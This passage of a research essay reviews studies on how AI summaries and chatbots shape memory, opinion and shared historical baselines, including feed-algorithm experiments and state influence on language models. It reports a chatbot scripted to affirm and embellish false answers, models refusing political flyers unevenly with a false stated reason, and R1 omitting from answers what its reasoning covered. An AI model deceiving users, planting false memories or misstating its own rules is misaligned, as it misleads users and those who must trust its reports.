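| Chatbot run by a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the language model lasted the week almost unchanged. But the control group made more errors as time passed, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 points to 16. Over a longer period, ordinary forgetting might narrow it further.

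The chatbot was also unusually misleading, because Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone wrongly confirmed the detail about the car, the chatbot called the answer correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the person's attention. The leading questions alone, asked on a form, accounted for about 11 points of the effect over the control group. Having a scripted chatbot ask them added about 5 points, which could be chance, and the language model's agreement and embellishments added about 10 more.

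*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of summaries and chatbots. After reading an article, 180 people either read an honest or misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and also made people less confident in their accurate memories. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, but the difference could have been due to chance.

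This result doesn't fit easily with the crash experiment. It comes from a study with only about 36 people in each of its five conditions, which could easily have missed a moderate effect. The crash experiment also tested a single visual detail after at least a day, when many people would have been unsure of it anyway. Together, the two experiments suggest that a misleading summary can badly damage a weak memory, but that a large effect isn't guaranteed.

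AI-altered pictures have a similar effect on memory. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 images and, after an unrelated task, saw either the same images again or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as those who saw the unaltered images. Some edits added soldiers to a scene, while others removed visible effects of climate change. Removing those effects resembles a shifted baseline, since it changes what a person thinks a place looked like. The participants had seen the originals only a short time earlier, though, while few people ever see a dated original image of a coastline or a glacier.

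Police forces already use AI to draft incident reports, which officers are supposed to check. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested how such reports affect readers who already know the facts. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation made their memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

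Spearing and colleagues also tried asking people to monitor the report actively for errors and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. Both safeguards largely reduced the damage, whereas in the crash experiment a label saying that AI had written the text made no clear difference. A general warning leaves readers to decide what to doubt, but these safeguards gave them a task or the evidence itself. The footage is a dated record of the event, so its success supports the sceptics' view that people can correct AI errors when records survive. However, someone has to watch the footage, and most people use AI summaries to save time.

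### When AI summaries help people learn

All these experiments planted falsehoods. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people learn from AI-written history when its facts are sound. In the first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when some 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. Half read a summary by ChatGPT, and half read a text adapted from a blog post by labour historians at the University of Washington. Those who read the AI summary got more answers right on a short factual quiz afterwards.

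The design gave the AI text an advantage. The researchers had ChatGPT write five quiz questions from the historians' text. Then, in a separate session, they gave it those questions with their answers and asked for a summary that would let readers answer them. This kept invented facts out of the summary, but it also meant that only the AI text was written to fit the quiz. The first experiment would have been fairer if its questions had come from a third source.

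A second experiment, with about 1,900 people chosen to resemble the US population, compared AI summaries with Wikipedia articles on the strike and on student protests by a group called the Third World Liberation Front. Readers of the AI summaries again scored higher, whether or not they knew that AI had written the text, and across levels of income, education and digital skill. They also scored higher when the researchers had ChatGPT give the summary a political slant.

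A slanted summary can teach readers the correct number of strikers and still change what they think of the strike. A companion paper, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), examined this effect on opinion. According to AlphaGalileo's press release, *AI's hidden bias*, summaries with a liberal slant moved readers of every political leaning towards more liberal opinions, while a conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservative readers. Karell adds in the release that a liberal slant may also arise without anyone asking for one. A factual quiz would not measure these effects, but people's sense of what was normal in 1919 depends on such opinions as well as on figures.

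In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared learning from AI summaries with learning from ordinary search results across seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants read about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used AI summaries felt less invested in their advice and wrote thinner, less original advice that other people were less willing to follow. The difference remained even when both groups had access to the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute it to summaries sparing people the work of opening pages, choosing between them and putting the pieces together.

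These findings are compatible because the experiments compared different things. Karell and colleagues gave both groups a finished text, and those who read the clearer one scored higher on a quiz. Melumad and Yun compared reading a finished text with searching for information oneself, and asked participants to use what they had learned. In the crash experiment, the text was clear but wrong. Someone who reads a summary of burglary since 1995 might therefore remember the 1995 figure better than if they had read the police bulletin. They would remember it just as well if it were wrong. They might also struggle to explain why a change in definition makes the comparison doubtful.

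AI summaries teach people effectively, which partly supports the argument about hidden drift, since that argument depends on people remembering what AI systems report. Remembering the summaries could leave people better or worse informed, depending on how accurate the summaries are and what people would have read instead.

### From one person's memory to a society's baseline

The longest interval in these experiments was a week, but shifting baselines develop over decades. A false memory that lasts a week may be gone months later. It could also grow stronger if the person keeps encountering the same false detail. An experiment in which people read one text once cannot establish either outcome.

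Most of the experiments also tested memory of single events, such as a crash or a robbery. A sense of what is normal builds up from many events, and people may store it differently. Someone can misremember the sign at one junction and still have a good idea of how dangerous the town's roads used to be. But few people remember exactly what a flat rented for in 2010 or how many burglaries happened in a year, and these half-remembered quantities are more like the detail of the road sign than the crash itself.

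For many baselines, people have no memory of their own to distort. A resident who attended the council debates of 2030 might let a chatbot's account replace what she heard, as in the misinformation experiments. Her neighbour, who moved to town in 2045, is learning about those debates for the first time, which is closer to reading about the Seattle strike, and she has no memory that could make her doubt the account. As the people who were there die or move away, most residents will be like the neighbour, and experiments on eyewitnesses will become less relevant to the town's baseline.

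The number of people who misremember an event also depends on how many read an error about it. Suppose 10,000 people watch a council vote and 1,000 of them later read an AI summary of it. If 5% of the summaries get a detail wrong, 50 people read the error. An effect as large as the one in the crash experiment would leave about 19 more of them wrong than if their summaries had been accurate. If all 1,000 read the same error, about 390 more would be wrong, which is still only 4% of those who watched.

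People also talk to one another, which could correct the error or spread it. In *Mnemonic convergence in social networks* (2016), Alin Coman and colleagues formed fourteen groups of ten people, who studied the same material and then discussed it in a series of online conversations. The members' memories grew more alike, and who talked to whom affected how much. This is some of the best evidence that small distortions in individual memory can add up to a shared version of the past, but the groups were tiny and the study did not involve AI.

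Nobody has yet followed people for years to see whether AI summaries change what they consider normal. A study could randomly assign people to receive monthly AI summaries of local rents, with accurate figures going back to either 1995 or 2015. After three years, the researchers would ask everyone what a normal rent is and how much rents have risen within living memory. If the 2015 group gave a higher normal rent and a smaller rise, that would suggest accurate AI summaries can change what people consider normal.

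## Whether AI divides or standardizes what people see

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser predicted that personalized websites would change people's picture of the world without their noticing, a claim similar to the argument about hidden drift. Researchers have since tested his prediction with search audits, browser data and experiments on tens of thousands of people. Their results are a useful guide to the effects of AI, which depend heavily on whether everyone gets the same wrong answer or different people get different ones.

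### What Pariser predicted

*The Filter Bubble* (Pariser, 2011) dates the change to December 2009, when Google began customizing search results for each user. Pariser told WNYC Studios about two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got information about the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got stock tips. He told the New Statesman that Facebook was showing him updates only from friends whose politics he shared. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), he defined a person's filter bubble as the "personal universe of information" that personalized filters build around them online.

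The argument contains three predictions that researchers could test:

1. Personalization is strong, so people who make the same search get substantially different results.
2. It shows people fewer opposing views than they would otherwise see.
3. As a result, people's political opinions move further apart.

Pariser also expected the bubble to be hard to detect. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, he points out that people who turn on Fox News have chosen a filter and can guess how it leans. Personalized filters come to them unasked, and their bias is nearly impossible to see from the inside. AI summaries at the top of search results also appear unasked. But Pariser thought people would lose a common picture of the world, while the hidden-drift argument is that they may come to share a wrong one.

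### Personalized search

Studies of search engines found little support for the first prediction. In 2013 Aniko Hannak and colleagues compared the Google results of 200 people with those of fresh accounts making the same searches. On average, personalization changed 11.7% of the results. Only the user's location and whether they were logged in to a Google account measurably affected the results. Before Germany's 2017 federal election, thousands of volunteers installed a browser add-on that searched for parties and politicians at set times and sent the results to researchers. Most volunteers got largely the same links, and many of the differences were regional.

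*Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) compared the links Google showed people with the links they followed. Northeastern University reports that the study covered 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 results for 418 people in 2020. People's politics had only a small and inconsistent relationship with how many partisan or unreliable news sources Google showed them, but a more consistent one with the results they chose, so any filter bubbles they were in came mostly from their own choices.

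This result is reassuring about lists of links, where readers choose which sources to read. It may not hold for chatbots, which make much of that choice before the reader sees an answer.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Pariser's second prediction was more likely to come true on social media, where feeds draw on people's friends. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that in 2020 the median US Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of the 231 million monthly users, or nearly 48 million people, got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Most of this content wasn't political, and news made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

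These figures don't separate the algorithm's choices from people's choice of friends. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) separated the two better in an experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. During the 2020 US election, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that put the newest posts first. On Facebook, the usual algorithm showed people less from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences than this feed did, which modestly supports the second prediction.

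The third prediction failed in both experiments. After three months with the chronological feed, users were no less polarized than those who had kept the algorithm. Nyhan and colleagues tested the bubble more directly by cutting the share of like-minded content in people's feeds from 53.7% to 36.2%, also for three months. The change had no measurable effect among 23,377 users on eight sets of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, a small effect by the usual standards of social science.

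*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) describes a related experiment that may matter more for baselines. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut the share of political news by more than half. Polarization did not change, but participants knew less about the news. Baselines consist largely of what people know, and knowledge may change more easily than political opinion. The evidence is mixed, however, since the chronological feed left political knowledge unchanged.

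Outside critics Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out a problem with the comparison between feeds in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* While the experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of untrustworthy news in the algorithmic feed fell by about 24% during roughly the same period. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. The episode also shows that a company can change what researchers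 are measuring without the researchers reporting the change.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For ethical reasons, the Facebook experiments weakened people's existing bubbles, but strengthening a bubble might have a larger effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a website built to resemble YouTube. Participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just seen and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

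The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Attitudes changed little. In one of the three experiments with this design, conservatives shifted by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. A fourth experiment showed people increasingly extreme videos to test whether recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole". Across all four experiments, with 8,883 participants, Liu and colleagues found little sign of mass radicalization.

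Sessions averaged 23 minutes. That is much longer than the exposure in most experiments on persuasion, but very short beside years of daily viewing.

### The experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gave new support to part of Pariser's forecast. Working without the cooperation of X, formerly Twitter, the researchers paid active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

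| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who stayed on their original feed. All four effects of switching the algorithm on are larger than chance would readily explain, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Too few participants can't be the reason, because the group that could switch it off was about three times as large as the group that could switch it on.

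Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, some people followed them, and the posts kept coming after the algorithm was off. If so, switching an algorithm off after years of use would reveal little about its earlier effects, which could also explain the Facebook results. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey missed. They were older and better educated, although adjusting for such differences didn't change the result.

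The study doesn't renew the case for filter bubbles. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties, and the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%. It favoured activists from each user's own side, but overall it tilted everyone's feed in the same direction. It also cut posts from news organizations by 58%. A shared tilt that people don't notice is closer to what the hidden-drift argument describes than to Pariser's expectation that filters would push people apart.

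The tilt may predate X's current ownership. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports an experiment, with a control group of nearly two million daily users, in which the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. This need not have been deliberate. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever held people's attention, which in that setting happened to be conservative. The same ranking method could favour the left in other settings.

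### What short experiments cannot show

Small effects could build up over years. If a feed moved opinion by 0.01 standard deviations every three months, the experiments described here would probably not detect it. If those shifts added up, they would total 0.4 standard deviations after ten years. They might not add up, since the effects of persuasion often fade. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X. Showing people fewer of these posts made them less angry and sad while using the feed, but the researchers could not detect the difference afterwards.

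Most feed experiments also change what a few thousand people see while leaving the rest of the platform alone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that such experiments miss any effect on what people write. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people with a chronological feed will see them too, so comparing the two kinds of feed would not reveal the increase.

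The structure of a debate can also change without measurably changing the individuals in it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would consistently reduce the segregation of political debate on X, because people would spread their attention more evenly among the leaders they already follow. An experiment that surveyed those people individually might find no change in how polarized they were.

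Pariser's critics were therefore right about search, and mostly right that personalization alone doesn't polarize people within a few months. The longer-term claim remains largely untested after fifteen years. None of these experiments measured what people thought the past was like, so even the clearest null results don't rule out a shift in what people remember as normal.

### How AI answers could divide people

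Chatbots can personalize more thoroughly than a list of links because they can adapt an answer's wording to the question and to earlier conversations. People also contribute to the slant through the questions they ask. In 2024 Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found in two experiments that people asked more one-sided questions when they used an AI search system than when they used ordinary search. A model that shared their opinion made the bias worse. Similarly, people's own choices on Google contributed more to the slant than the algorithm did, but a chatbot responds to a one-sided question with a finished answer instead of a list of links.

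Language divides people even without personalization. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same question, different history* using 21 disputes over who invented or discovered something. In Russia, for example, people credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In June 2026 the researchers put questions about these disputes to 11 models in 12 languages and analysed 75,896 answers. The table shows how often the answers named some of the claimants.

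| Claimant | Asked in the claimant's associated language | Asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov, radio (Russian) | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, printing (Chinese) | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont, aeroplane (Portuguese) | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci, telephone (Italian) | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers, aeroplane (English) | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton, calculus (English) | 100% | 100% |

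After Guey and colleagues controlled for the length of the answer, the form of the question, the claimant's prominence, and how heavily the claimant's country commemorates them, asking in the associated language still raised the odds of a mention by about 80%. For a claimant with an even chance of being named, that would be a rise from 50% to about 64%. The most likely cause is the text available in each language, some of which comes from state media, but the researchers could not examine the models' training data. The size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language didn't explain the effect.

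Despite these differences, the answers have much in common. Only 4.6% of them presented one claimant as the inventor and named no rival. The Wright brothers appear in nearly every answer about the aeroplane, whatever the language, while Santos-Dumont appears in only some. Someone who asks only in English therefore gets the widely known figure and is less likely to hear of the local rival. The wording of the question also matters. Open questions such as "Who invented the aeroplane?" produced a single-name answer 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% for questions that mentioned two names, which a person can ask only if they already know about the dispute.

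The study has weaknesses. Language models classified the answers and no human coders checked a sample, although two of the models agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who was named. Nine of the twelve languages are European. Guey and colleagues also chose questions that countries disagree about, so the results can't show how much answers differ on ordinary questions about rents or crime.

### How AI answers could make people's views more alike

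People's accounts of the past vary by language. *Cross-Language Evolution of Divergent Collective Memory Around the Arab Spring* (2024) compared Wikipedia articles about the uprisings that began across the Arab world in late 2010. Most of the links that editors added to put the events in context appeared in only one language edition, so each edition connected the same uprisings to largely different people, places and events.

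Chatbots may narrow these differences. In *Synchronization of Collective Historical Memories across Space and Time*, Chen, Tai and colleagues (2025) questioned three language models about five historical events in seven languages. The models' accounts agreed across languages more than people's did, and the models agreed more about remote events than about recent ones. If that holds generally, AI will standardize accounts of the past most for events that no living person can remember. This is only a first indication, because the study covered just five events and the finding comes from a conference poster whose abstract gives no figures.

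Guey and colleagues found that AI answers about inventors differ between languages, but they had no human answers to compare them with. Chen and colleagues compared AI answers with human ones and found that the AI answers differed less between languages. The two findings are compatible. Someone who switched from a Russian encyclopedia to a chatbot might still read about Popov in most answers, but read more about Marconi than before.

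Different companies' models also tend to produce similar text. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. A metaphor has no correct answer, so accuracy can't explain the similarity. It also can't explain the errors that models shared in tests of estimates and legal questions. But models can differ a good deal on a less familiar subject, as they did when writing opening scenes about the murder of Moritz Schlick.

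If people do receive similar summaries, their opinions could move together. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. People's attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly twice the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook. But the researchers measured attitudes right after people saw a single page, so the shift might not last. They also chose the slant of each summary, so the experiment doesn't show which way real ones lean.

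### Why the direction matters for a baseline

Suppose the council's courtesy score falls from 100 in 2030 to 80 in 2050, as before, and everyone knows the current score. In one version of the town, the chatbots tell every resident that the 2030 score was 90. In another, they tell half of the residents that it was 100, which is correct, and the other half that it was 80. In both versions, the average answer is 90 and the average error is 10 points.

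In the uniform town, everyone sees a fall of 10 points. Because they all agree, the figure seems confirmed, and nobody has a reason to check the archive. In the divided town, half of the residents see a fall of 20 points and the other half see none. Two residents picked at random have an even chance of disagreeing, and a group of five has about a 94% chance of including people who saw each figure. When both figures come up, at least one must be wrong, and the residents can check the 2030 transcripts to find out which.

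The divided town has a problem too, because a council that needs broad agreement may do nothing while half the town denies that anything has changed. If every chatbot gave the correct figure of 100, uniformity would be much better, because everyone would see the whole decline and could argue about what to do instead of what had happened. Uniformity therefore has the larger effect on a shared baseline, since the whole town starts from the same figure, right or wrong, but division is more useful for discovering that a figure is wrong.

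Residents can discover the disagreement only if people who got different answers talk to each other. If speakers of two languages are given different figures, and nine conversations in ten stay within one language, only one in ten will bring the two figures together. Even then, each side may decide that the other is biased and not check the archived transcripts. Guey and colleagues note that users get no indication that an answer depends on the language they asked in. With a note that answers to the same question in Russian usually name someone else, readers could discover the disagreement without meeting a Russian speaker.

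## How states shape what language models say about the past

One reason that chatbots' answers about the past differ between languages may be that governments influence what people publish in each one. States have long shaped memory through schoolbooks, monuments and censorship. They can influence language models in four main ways:

- They make rules about what models may tell people.
- Developers train models to refuse or avoid certain subjects, sometimes to comply with those rules.
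- State control of the media changes the text that developers collect for training.
- States and their supporters publish material online for AI systems to find.

Rules bind only the companies that want to do business in a country, but state media and planted articles can affect models built anywhere.

### Rules in China and the United States

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the country's image. The measures also ban discrimination and false, harmful information. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment.

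The Chinese government says the measures balance development and security. Supporters can argue that they hold chatbots to the standards that Chinese publishers already follow, and that any state has reason to worry about systems that invent inflammatory claims. The rules also harmed the technology less than many people expected. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship.

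The main objection is that many of the answers are about the same authorities who decide what is false or harmful. A ban on false information can't protect the historical record if historians aren't allowed to publish the evidence showing which account is false.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring the language models that US federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Vendors must not build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order cites an AI system that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in the images it generated. Those images were historically inaccurate, and Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people over them in 2024.

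The order's defenders can point out that it doesn't regulate the public market and lets vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions they give their models. Critics reply that an official still has to decide which account of, say, Reconstruction is accurate and which is ideological. The order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of an ideology to avoid. Since companies tend to sell agencies versions of the models everyone else uses, a condition in a federal contract could also change the answers the public gets.

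US regulators have since looked beyond purchases. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative.

The Chinese measures are far broader than the US order because they govern what the public may read and rule out whole subjects. But both governments have given themselves a say in which version of history is acceptable. Researchers could test whether the US order has had any effect by asking a vendor's models from before and after July 2025 the same historical questions.

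### Refusals, omissions and official wording

In June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, and possibly thousands, while crushing pro-democracy protests around Tiananmen Square. A chatbot asked about these events might refuse to answer, describe the students' demands but leave out the killings, or adopt the government's wording and say that the authorities restored order. After a refusal, readers at least know that something is missing, but they could mistake either of the other answers for a complete account.

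*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites research that documented extensive moderation of Tiananmen, Tibet and other topics in Chinese models, and that distinguished outright refusals from evasive answers. Another study Ko cites found that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its output. This suggests that the restrictions are at least partly in the weights, so downloading the model would avoid a filter on the company's website but not these restrictions.

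Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, measured how often R1 suppresses information. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. They calculated a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

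If four of the topic's words appear in the reasoning and one appears in the answer, the score is 25. R1 returned an error or a blank reply for 12 topics (1.9%). Another 72 topics (11.1%) scored zero because the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer used none of the topic's words. Some of those answers were plainly about something else, though the test could also count a careful paraphrase as an omission. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires, produced either result.

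Qiu and colleagues looked for subtler gaps by giving R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and comparing V3's answer with R1's. R1 tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilization, and sometimes added language close to state propaganda. The comparison probably misses some omissions, because V3 comes from the same company and may leave out the same things.

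Historical issues were among the most heavily censored categories, along with the legal system and politics. But only 19 of the 646 topics fell under historical issues, so the finding is weak evidence of how R1 treats history in general.

Other Chinese models show the same pattern as DeepSeek. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models or model families, and several from elsewhere, 145 questions about Chinese politics. Some questions came from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese-language site in 2015. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and the answers they gave were shorter and less accurate. These gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were simply worse.

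In February 2026, Ko tested 17 models for official wording about Taiwan by asking them ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko interprets this difference as a deliberate effort to spread Beijing's position abroad.

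That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Ten questions are too few to establish intent, and an answer failed automatically if it contained a phrase such as "One China principle", even if it was only explaining what Beijing claims. Ko, who did most of the scoring, also sits in Taiwan's legislature. The extreme scores are still informative, since strict marking alone is unlikely to have produced ten passes for one model and none for another.

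### Refusals to criticize leaders

Models built in the US also refuse to criticize some governments more often than others. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK or the US. They refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which all enforce laws against criticizing those in power.

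The researchers asked in English from an Australian internet address, so none of those laws applied to the user. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups, so they were not simply more cautious about everything to do with the restrictive countries.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the permissive group and 59% for the restrictive one. Some other breakdowns are less reliable. The Oversight Board reports that Gemini 3 Flash never refused such a request, but also gives it a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan.

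The explanations for the refusals were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it couldn't target any world leader, "regardless of country". But it made all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would think the rule applied to everyone.

The Board couldn't determine the cause. Developers may have trained the models to avoid putting protesters at legal or physical risk, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training text. The test concerned living leaders, so it provides little evidence of how models describe the past. But historians use flyers and satire as evidence of what people objected to. If protesters come to rely on AI to write them, uneven refusals could make dissent in some countries look rarer to later historians than it was.

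### State media in the training text

A government that controls its newspapers can affect foreign models without contacting the companies that build them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six linked studies, five of them about China, to trace how this could happen.

The first study searched for official text in CulturaX, a public training collection with about 189 million Chinese-language documents. Waight and colleagues compared these documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts and nearly 200,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political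 leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the documents with matching wording came from known government or news sites. The rest came from elsewhere on the Chinese internet, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of these documents.

Companies don't publish the training text of their commercial models, so the second study tested five of these models for memorized phrases. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases and checked whether its output closely matched the rest. The models passed this test for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases from state media, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

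In the third study, the researchers trained versions of Llama 2, a small open model, on extra Chinese text. One version was trained on news scripted by the government, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary web text. They then asked each version and the original model questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o choose the answer more favourable to the government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time. It chose the answer from the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

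When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

The fourth study put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which had been translated to hide their original language. For questions about China, they picked the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives a typical example. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

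In the fifth study, the pattern held for questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. The researchers also looked at how people used ChatGPT for Chinese politics, and found that half of the political requests in their sample were for written work, such as school essays or workplace documents. Slanted answers could therefore enter new records under a student's or employee's name.

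The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable answers in its language were to its government, compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

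| Study | Kind of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official text in a training collection | Descriptive | Whether the text changes any answers |
| Memorized phrases | Indirect | Which sources the models learned them from, and with what effect |
| Extra training | Causal, for a small open model | How large the effect is in commercial models |
| Questions in two languages | Causal for the language of the question, but not for state media | Whether uncensored Chinese writing is also more favourable |
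| Real users' questions | The same as for the two-language test | Whether the answers change what users believe |
| Comparison of countries | Correlational | What else differs between countries with more and less press freedom |

Only the extra-training study changed a model's training data and measured the result. It may overstate the effect, because the official news came last in training and later text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state media control best explains all six results together. Their argument is convincing for China, where each step has some direct support, but for the other countries it is a reasonable inference from a correlation.

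The studies do not show that Beijing set out to manipulate US models (Fortune, 2026), but intent may matter little to the outcome. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block AI companies, so a developer who gathers whatever is available will tend to collect the government's version of events.

The main audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers have since repeated three of the studies on current ones. Although models have improved greatly in two years, a co-author reports that every current model the team tested still gives more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

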